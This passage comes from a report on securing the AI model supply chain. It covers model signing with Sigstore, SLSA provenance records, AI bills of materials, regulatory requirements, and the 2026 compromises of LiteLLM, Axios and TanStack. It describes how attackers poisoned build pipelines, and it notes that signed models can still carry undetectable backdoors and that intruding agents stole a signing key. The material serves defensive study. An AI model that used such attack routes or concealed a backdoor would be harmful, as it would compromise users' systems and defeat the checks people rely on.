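| Someone alters one weight in model.safetensors | The file's hash doesn't match | Failure |
| Someone adds helper.py | The manifest doesn't list this file | Failure |
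| Someone renames tokenizer.json to tokens.json | One listed file is missing and one file is unlisted | Failure |

Users can turn off the second check with an option to ignore unsigned files, listed in Sigstore's *Releases*, the program's release notes. Ignoring unsigned files is risky because some loaders run any file with the right name. Older versions of Diffusers ran a file called None.py if they found one, so an attacker could have added that file without changing anything the publisher had signed. The release notes also list a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that made the program report success even after verification had failed.

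Publishers can also leave files out when they sign. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper says publishers on open hubs rarely do this and treat templates and settings as freely editable.

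Hashing a model of several hundred gigabytes takes a while, so the program can split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. *Sentry* (2025) presents a system designed to speed up hashing for very large models and datasets. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it, since someone could alter the files in between.

### Signing with a key or with a login

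Traditionally, a publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The publisher may use the same keys for years, so it has to store the private key safely, replace it from time to time and warn every user if someone steals it. Google (2025) argued that the average developer would not want to do all this, and recommended Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF supports.

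Sigstore uses a new key for each signature and ties it to an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Threat Model* goes through the process for a publisher called Alice:

1. Alice logs in to an account with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider gives her computer a token that proves it.
2. Her computer makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
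3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to Alice's account. It also publishes the certificate in a public log.
4. Her computer signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a second public log, which records the time.

The computer then destroys the private key, and the certificate soon expires. Someone who checks the signature a year later can still rely on it, because the second log shows that Alice signed while the certificate was valid.

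Both logs are append-only. If an operator deleted or changed an old entry, anyone who had been monitoring the log could detect it. Alice can also search the logs for signatures in her name that she didn't make.

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), an automated job on GitHub, GitLab or Google Cloud can sign a model under its own identity. A company can then require its models to carry the signature of its release system, which no employee can produce by logging in.

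A dishonest publisher could sign two versions of a model and send one of them to a single customer, although Google says the log makes it impossible to give different users different models. Both signatures would be in the log, but somebody would have to notice the extra one and ask about it.

### When a key, a login or the hub is compromised

The table shows what an attacker gains from taking over each part of the system. All but the first and last rows follow Sigstore's own analysis.

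| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's long-lived key | Sign anything as that publisher | Users must hear of the theft and stop trusting the key |
| A publisher's login account | Sign anything as that publisher | The signatures appear in the public log |
| The login provider | Sign as any of its users | The signatures appear in the public log |
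| Sigstore's certificate authority | Sign as anyone | The certificates appear in a log, and Sigstore can revoke trust in the authority |
| Sigstore's log of signatures | Make an expired certificate look valid, or deny that a real signature exists | Independent monitors may notice changes to the log |
| The model hub | Replace or delete files, but not sign as the publisher | Users who verify the signature will notice |

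The public log lets an owner find out that an attacker has used a stolen login, but only if the owner or someone else is watching the log. Even with monitoring, the log does not stop the attacker, who might have hours or days before anyone reacts. Sigstore provides a free monitoring tool and recommends two-factor authentication on every account used for signing.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model is true only for users who refuse unsigned models, since an intruder could delete the signature along with the original files. The intruder could also put back an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

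Signatures give weaker protection if the hub does the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs each model automatically during upload. The hub confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, so publishers don't have to do anything. But an intruder who controlled the hub could sign as any of its publishers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained a key that the company used to sign identity tokens. In a system like Kaggle's prototype, such a key might be enough to forge any publisher's signature.

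### Knowing whose signature to expect

Anyone with an email account can sign a model, so verification is useful only to someone who already knows which identity should have signed. Sigstore's *model_signing* explains that the program therefore has a default method for signing but none for verifying. To verify a model, the user has to supply either a public key or the expected identity and login provider.

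IBM signs its Granite language models and publishes these details in *Signature verification*. The signature should come from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` through IBM's own login service. Checking the login service matters too, because a careless provider might let a stranger register under IBM's address. Users should also get the expected identity from somewhere other than the model's page on the hub, since an intruder who can replace the model can probably edit the page.

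### Who signs models now

Nvidia is the largest known user of OMS. Since March 2025, it has signed every model shortly before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, which marks these models "Signed". According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, Nvidia also uses OMS to sign agent skills (folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents).

Most of Nvidia's customers probably never check the signatures. Its NIM software, which downloads and runs the models, automatically compares only checksums. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check a signature themselves: they find the exact version of the model, download it and its signature separately, fetch Nvidia's certificate and run the OMS program. The certificate comes from the same Nvidia service as the model, so a customer who fetches it afresh each time would not be protected if an intruder controlled that service.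 In the instructions' example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the signature proves that Nvidia published this copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released.

IBM still describes its signing of Granite models as experimental. In one case study, OpenSSF names Kaggle as a hub that has adopted OMS but also calls the work there a prototype and an experiment.

Hugging Face's older system of signed Git commits relies on the hub's own checks. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not reveal its users' public keys, so even the researchers had to rely on the website's label. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in just 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) in 2023, and only two verified organisations had any. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, or any count of OMS signatures on the site.

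CoSAI wants hubs to verify signatures when they receive a model, and to consider rejecting the model if the signature is invalid or the folder contains unlisted files. This would mainly protect the hub's own systems, because users should still verify the signature themselves.

### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Even if every developer signed their models, the signatures would not cover the quantized GGUF files that volunteers make from them. Volunteers could sign their own files, but a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored file.

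A better check would be to repeat the conversion and see whether it gives the same bytes. This works well for ordinary software, and more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, are identical when someone else rebuilds them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 had usable files. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of them. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the GGUF format has no place to describe the machine and compiler that produced the file.

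The compiler matters because it can change how the computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. Some processors can also multiply and add in one step, and if the compiler uses that step, the computer rounds only at the end and gets 1.2321 − 1.23 = 0.0021. The quantization program does many such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can lead it to store different bytes.

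Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversion for four repositories whose descriptions were unusually complete. Following the descriptions alone, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the popular Q4_K_M format. When they also worked out the rounding setting and, for some models, how the publisher had treated each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested. Publishers could adopt it with little loss of quality, since it made the models only 0.06% worse at predicting text.

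An approximate match does not rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could change up to about 0.2% of the weights by one step each, and the differences would look like ordinary rounding. A more targeted change evaded their statistical test entirely.

### Recording how a model was made

A provenance attestation records how the publisher made the files, which a signature over them does not. It can take the form of an in-toto statement, which OMS signatures also use. The statement identifies its subject by hash and makes a claim about it. In an OMS signature the claim is the list of files, while in a provenance attestation it is an account of how someone produced the subject. The usual format for that account comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project.

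Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Google's gemma-3-1b-it on 20,000 anonymised letters so that the model can summarise them, then shares it with other hospitals. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists the main fields of an SLSA record, which might contain the following for this model.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of the fine-tuned model |
| Builder | The cloud service that ran the training |
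| Build definition | The training script, fixed by its commit hash |
| Parameters | Three passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00002 |
| Dependencies | The hashes of the base model, the letters and the software image |

SLSA grades such records by how hard they are to forge. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, from 0, which requires nothing, to 3.

At level 1, the training system writes the record automatically, but nobody has to sign it. The record helps the hospital catch its own mistakes, such as training on last year's letters, but anyone could edit it afterwards.

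Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the training job and sign the record. An employee who replaced the model after training could not produce a matching record. But the employee might be able to write a training script that steals the service's signing key while the job runs, then use the key to sign a false record.

To reach level 3, the service must keep the signing key out of reach of the customer's code and stop one job from affecting another. Forging a record then requires finding a serious flaw in the service.

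A hospital that receives the model still has to compare the record with what it expects. If an employee swapped the letters for a poisoned set before training, a level 3 record would accurately list the hash of the poisoned set. The other hospitals would notice the swap only if they knew the hash of the correct set.

An SLSA record for software typically names source code that people can read. A model's most important inputs are its data and its parent model, and publishers often reveal neither. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models had no base model to name because they were trained from scratch, but every model had training data.

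Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose separate signed statements about a model's data, code, settings, hardware and training run, all tied to the model's hash. It isn't settled how such statements should be combined with an OMS signature. GitHub user ralphbean asked the project's developers whether the signature should also cover the hashes of the other statements. Including the hashes would require the publisher to finish every statement before signing, but without them an intruder could remove a statement and the signature would still be valid.

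### Checking a training run without repeating it

Rebuilding a software package usually takes minutes or hours, but repeating the training of a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and few outsiders have the data. Even a faithful repeat would seldom give the same bytes, because graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Changing the order slightly changes the rounding, and these differences grow over thousands of training steps.

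One alternative is to have the hardware produce evidence of the training as it runs. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't easily inspect or alter. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software it started there.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that uses this feature of Intel's processors. The system hashes every input and output of each stage of the work and signs the resulting record with a key from the protected area. Each record also contains the hash of the record for every input, so someone can trace the finished model back to the data, and a change to any earlier record would break the chain. Atlas keeps the records in an extended version of Sigstore's log.

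Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. Checking the records takes longer for larger models, but storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut the time by up to half. The researchers call these results preliminary. They also cite another group's measurement of less than 10% overhead for models such as Llama 2 in Intel's protected environments.

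These figures are a poor guide to training a frontier model, which takes thousands of graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting graphics processors was still a problem in early 2025. Atlas also does not address physical attacks on the hardware, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suggests combining these proofs with provenance records. The records would show which datasets the trainer was allowed to use, and the proof would show which batches of data the training actually used.

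### A signed model can still be backdoored

Malware can carry a valid signature. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, cites the attack on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. The attackers put malware into an update before the company signed it, and customers installed the signed update. Level 3 of SLSA is meant to make this kind of tampering much harder, but it would not help against an employee who put malicious code into the official source.

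Signatures and build records would not reveal a backdoor in the hospital's base model either, and the fine-tuned version might well inherit it. CoSAI notes that a publisher can also sign claims about a model's behaviour, such as its score on a safety test. The signature proves who reported the score, but a model would probably get the same score with or without a backdoor.

Signed records would be more useful after someone discovered the backdoor. The other hospitals could search the records for the base model's hash and find every model descended from it, including renamed ones.

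## AI bills of materials and what governments require

To find every model built on a backdoored parent, the hospitals in the last example would need records that list the same things in the same form. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program. Unlike a provenance attestation, a BOM is an inventory that includes parts its author got from strangers and knows little about.

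### A BOM for one model

The hospital's BOM for its letter-summarising model might contain the following. The details are invented and the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | letter-summariser, version 1.2 |
| Supplier | Northside Hospital |
| Hash of the weights | 81f0… |
| Licence | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Base model | google/gemma-3-1b-it, commit 5d3e…, weights a94c… |
| Base model's training data | Unknown |
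| Fine-tuning data | 20,000 anonymised letters, hash 27b6…, not public |
| Training software | Transformers 5.3.0, PyTorch 2.10 |
| Author and date of this BOM | Northside Hospital, 4 May 2026 |

The base model's entry has two hashes because the weights hash doesn't cover the chat template or the configuration, and the commit hash does. "Unknown" is also a useful value, because an empty field could mean that there was nothing to report or that nobody looked.

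### SPDX and CycloneDX

The two dominant standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to AI. The volunteers considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, which became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. Only five model fields and six dataset fields are mandatory, because the group prioritized adoption over complete records.

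The two formats can hold much the same information but arrange it differently.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An AI package | A component of type `machine-learning-model` |
| Its parent | A link to another package (`descendantOf`) | A list of ancestors inside the component |
| Training data | A dataset package, linked by `trainedOn` | A component of type `data` |
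| Details of a dataset | Separate fields for size, collection, known bias and anonymisation | Mainly a description, its sensitivity and who is responsible for it |
| Training settings | A field for hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Fields for method and architecture; other settings go under general properties |
| Safety | One of four risk levels, plus text on limitations | Text on limitations, ethics and fairness |

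According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for tracking vulnerabilities. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, objects that SPDX doesn't distinguish training data from test data and that CycloneDX can't express how datasets relate to each other. The first objection seems out of date, since SPDX 3.0 has separate links for the two kinds of data.

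Neither standard has an agreed place for some of the evidence that matters most when loading a stranger's model. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) gives as examples the rules under which the loader opened the file and the results of tests on the running model.

### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated BOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free OWASP tool that reads a model's repository and writes a CycloneDX file.

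| Field | Share of BOMs that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The tool also gives each BOM a score out of 100. The average was 54.31, but this makes the records look better than they are, because every model got 20 points for basic fields, such as the version of the BOM format, and almost every model got the same 8 points for metadata. On the other 72 points, the average was about 29, before deductions for missing fields.

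Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 BOMs included the model's intended use or a performance measurement, although many model pages contain both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

The highest score was 68.7, and many of the 269 models that reached it were GGUF copies of well-known models. The score measures only whether fields are filled in, so false information can still raise it. The fake privacy filter on Hugging Face copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, and a scoring tool like this would have counted that description toward the filter's score.

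### Wrong licences and missing parents

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which many search tools use to compare sentences, is labelled Apache-2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 1,656 applications on GitHub. The model's page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, so their creators keep all rights by default, and three require anyone who shares a derived work to keep the same terms. A BOM that copied only the model's own licence would not show these problems.

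Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Of the 87,639 chains where all three had a declared licence, 37.5% lost some type of licence condition between dataset and application. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike licences did so in 4.7%. These label mismatches don't prove that a licence was breached, because it is disputed whether a model inherits the licence of its training data. The sample covers only popular models whose publishers list their datasets.

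A BOM can accurately copy a licence label that is itself wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. The people who attached the licence had no right to grant it, but a BOM would still have listed it as "MIT".

Records of a model's ancestry also depend on the publisher's word and are no more reliable. For example, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts how the Llama3-V project was found in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

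Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of a model's weights with those of 37 known base models. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. In a test, it identified the right parent for all 13 fine-tuned models and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated ones. Those comparisons are too few to show that false matches would be rare across millions of models, but a hub could use such a tool to pick out suspicious claims about a model's parent for a person to review.

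### Finding the affected systems

A BOM is most useful after someone discovers that a component is bad. The Transformers flaw of 2026 affected only machines with certain versions of the library and the optional kernels package. A company with an up-to-date BOM for each server could have found the exposed ones with a single search.

Searching for a bad model in the same way could be very important, because so many models share a few ancestors. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 109,211 related models and found that 98,436 of them (90%) descended from 161 base models.

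Searching for the bad model's hash would find only exact copies. To find models derived from it, the search has to follow the "base model" entry from one record to the next, and it can't continue past a missing entry. If 40% of derived models' records listed the parent, and the missing entries were distributed at random, the search would find 16% of the models two steps away and about 6% of those three steps away.

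A BOM can also be inaccurate or incomplete even if it is signed. The signature would show who wrote it, but a publisher who had poisoned a dataset could leave that dataset off the list.

### Which official texts are binding

Governments have begun to ask for such records, but most of the texts that mention AI BOMs are voluntary. The binding ones mostly require documentation without prescribing a format.

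| Text | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide them in the EU | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers of these systems and their suppliers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | Providers of these systems and their suppliers | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
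| EU Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM duty | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| US defence authorisation law for 2026 | The Defense Department, and contractors once it changes their contracts | Became law in December 2025 |
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Nobody | Published in May 2026 |
| CISA minimum elements for SBOMs | Nobody | Published on 29 July 2026 |
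| UK AI cyber security code | Nobody | Published in January 2025 |
| CERT-In guidelines, India | Nobody | Published on 9 July 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task. Its provider must document how it trained and tested the model and show this to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The provider must also give information to companies that build on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* gives the minimum list, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include a hash, so a company could receive all the required information and still be unable to tell whether it has the right file.

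The duty to inform these companies doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Providers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data. The Act therefore exempts many of the models that people download from a hub from this duty, although anyone writing a BOM for one needs the information it covers.

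Fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't automatically make a company its provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The hospital with its 20,000 letters probably wouldn't have these duties.

Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the provider's technical documentation to cover any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used them. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* now includes AI models among the things supplied.

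This article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, except those that supply general-purpose models. On a plain reading, a company that built a recruitment system on a downloaded Qwen model would need a written agreement with Alibaba. The article doesn't explain how this would work for a file that anyone can download without contacting the publisher.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table shows the two new dates, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

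### The Cyber Resilience Act and US rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to take care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't make their products insecure. They must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least the components a product uses directly, though they don't have to publish it. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether an SBOM has to list a model's weights, but it would have to list a library such as Transformers that the product used directly.

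US federal agencies have no common rule requiring suppliers to provide an AI BOM. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure practices. Agencies now set their own requirements and may ask for an SBOM in a contract. The defence law in the table requires the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering. The federal rules on DeepSeek concern a model's origin rather than the quality of its supplier's documentation.

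### Voluntary guidance

The most detailed official list of what an AI BOM should contain comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups: the BOM itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Under this list, a BOM should give the producer, version, hash, licence and training methods of each model, including third-party models, and any earlier model it came from. It should also give the origin, hash, licence and sensitivity of each dataset.

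Authors may enter "unknown" for a version or hash they can't obtain. The hash can be of the weights or other files, so a BOM could meet the guidance without covering the chat template. The working group acknowledges that a BOM alone doesn't provide enough security and recommends connecting it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

These elements add to the usual list for software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA worked with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries, including CERT-In, to update that list in the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Someone documenting an AI system should therefore use both lists.

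In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and partner agencies advised organisations to check datasets against hashes, and to ask the developers of third-party models where their training data came from and whether any of it was known to be compromised. The advice covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* mentions further guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, on pre-trained models and third-party datasets.

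Under the UK's code, an organisation that uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice, and should test released models again before using them. Developers should publish hashes of the model components they share. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but a customer could require it in a contract.

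CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity response team, added AI BOMs to its SBOM guidelines in 2025. The guidelines cover the components of AI systems, which would include a model from a hub. AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) describes them as detailed but not legally binding. India's securities regulator, however, requires the financial firms it supervises to keep SBOMs for their critical systems, under a framework from August 2024.

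### Cost, secrecy and volunteers

Companies object that these records cost too much to produce. Generating the files takes little work, as Erfan and colleagues' 97,940 BOMs show, but finding out later what went into a model takes much more. Language models can help, but they make mistakes. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that 54.17% of the model descriptions written this way were fully correct. One gave the wrong input format for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser, because it was based on a paper about an earlier version.

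Recording the facts during training is more reliable. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that takes settings and results from the logs of a training run and uses a language model only for the descriptive text. In a small test on eight projects, the researchers rated 59% of the tool's 124 entries perfect and 32% good. The entries taken from logs were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details.

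Developers also worry that a list of datasets could help competitors and attract copyright lawsuits. The AI Act protects trade secrets, and a supplier can show a BOM to customers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it. The supplier can also give a dataset's hash without its contents. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm which data the developer used, but a customer can't tell from it whether the data is poisoned or pirated.

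The third objection is that paperwork and legal risk would drive away volunteers, who produce many of the adapters and GGUF files on hubs. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that developers of open-source components other than general-purpose models should not have to meet these requirements. It only encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets. A company that uses a volunteer's file in a high-risk system still has to document it, but can't make the volunteer answer questions. Hubs could make documentation easier by filling in the details they already have, such as hashes, file formats and upload dates, and asking the volunteer only for the parent model and the training data.

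## Compromised software packages and how organisations control what they take in

The hospital's bill of materials listed only Transformers and PyTorch as training software, but installing those two also installs dozens of packages they depend on. Most come from public indexes, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and their code runs with all the user's permissions. Frontier laboratories depend on such packages too. In 2026 attackers got malicious packages onto OpenAI's machines and published a malicious version of Mistral's Python library.

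The largest of these attacks on AI software hit LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Many organisations also run it as a proxy, a server that passes all their requests on to AI models and therefore stores the keys to their accounts. LiteLLM was downloaded about 97 million times in 30 days in autumn 2026, including by automated systems, according to pepy.tech's *litellm*.

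### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attackers got in through Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of the project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step that runs the scanner in a build system. The tags then pointed to the malicious release, so even projects that had pinned the action to a tag received it, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

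LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy and always installed its newest version. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that published releases. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the publishing passwords were stored permanently in that environment. The compromised scanner could therefore read them.

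On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. They left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Version 1.82.7, uploaded at 10:39 UTC, ran its payload only when a program loaded the proxy, according to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and also contained a .pth file. Python reads such files every time it starts and runs certain lines in them as code, so this payload ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

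The payload searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. In a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every node.

The AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident. A plugin for the Cursor coding tool had installed LiteLLM as a dependency on one of its engineers' computers. The malware started a second Python process, which read the same .pth file and started a third, and so on until the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

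### How long it lasted and who was affected

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. The two download counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time, since their rates are similar, at about 1,020 downloads a minute for FutureSearch's count and 780 for PyPI's.

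PyPI also used its count to estimate how many people pin LiteLLM. Users normally install it about 1,700 times a minute, and anyone who had pinned an older version would not have received the malicious ones. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installations took the latest version. Many users did not directly choose the version, because another package installed LiteLLM for them. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

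People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the proxy) were safe, because it pinned its dependencies and did not use the PyPI packages. Estimates of the number of victims are rough. The security company CloudSEK put it at 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines, but *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (SC Media, 2026) notes that these figures reconstruct who was exposed and still need independent checking. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) gives a total of more than 1,000 compromised organisations for all the group's attacks.

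One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, a claim Mercor has not confirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). A laboratory can therefore be exposed by a bad package that only its supplier installed.

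### October 2026: a malicious release with a valid signature

After the attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's build system a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent password to steal. These measures would have stopped the March attack but not the next one.

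According to LiteLLM, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. Someone had committed a master key to a public repository in May, and Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that this led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious release. Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection if the attacker can also act as that person.

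PyPI offered the malicious version for about an hour and three-quarters, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary. This time the public Docker images were infected as well, for about two and a half hours. The payload again ran every time Python started. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the payload also stole the keys to AI accounts from the proxy's database.

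Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had made it. Neely (2026) recounts in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the attacker pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository. A provenance attestation might have helped, because an accurate one would have named that repository as the source, and a user who compared the name with the real one could have noticed the difference.

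### Attacks that reached OpenAI and Mistral

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, someone took over a maintainer's npm account and published malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Datadog, a monitoring company, judged it unrelated to TeamPCP's campaign.

One of these versions ran in the automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications, which had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that ChatGPT and Codex come from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malware as OpenAI's software. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but the company replaced it anyway. It blamed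 its own settings, which identified one component by a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for packages.

OpenAI then began introducing a minimum age for new packages, but it had not finished when the next attack came in May. Malware in TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, infected the machines of two employees, which did not yet have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that those employees could open. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace its certificates again. In both cases it found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or reached user data.

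The TanStack attack was part of a wave that security researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, Mistral's library for programs that use its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's servers directly and had never included the library, an example of how depending on fewer packages reduces a project's exposure to such attacks.

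### Ultralytics and torchtriton

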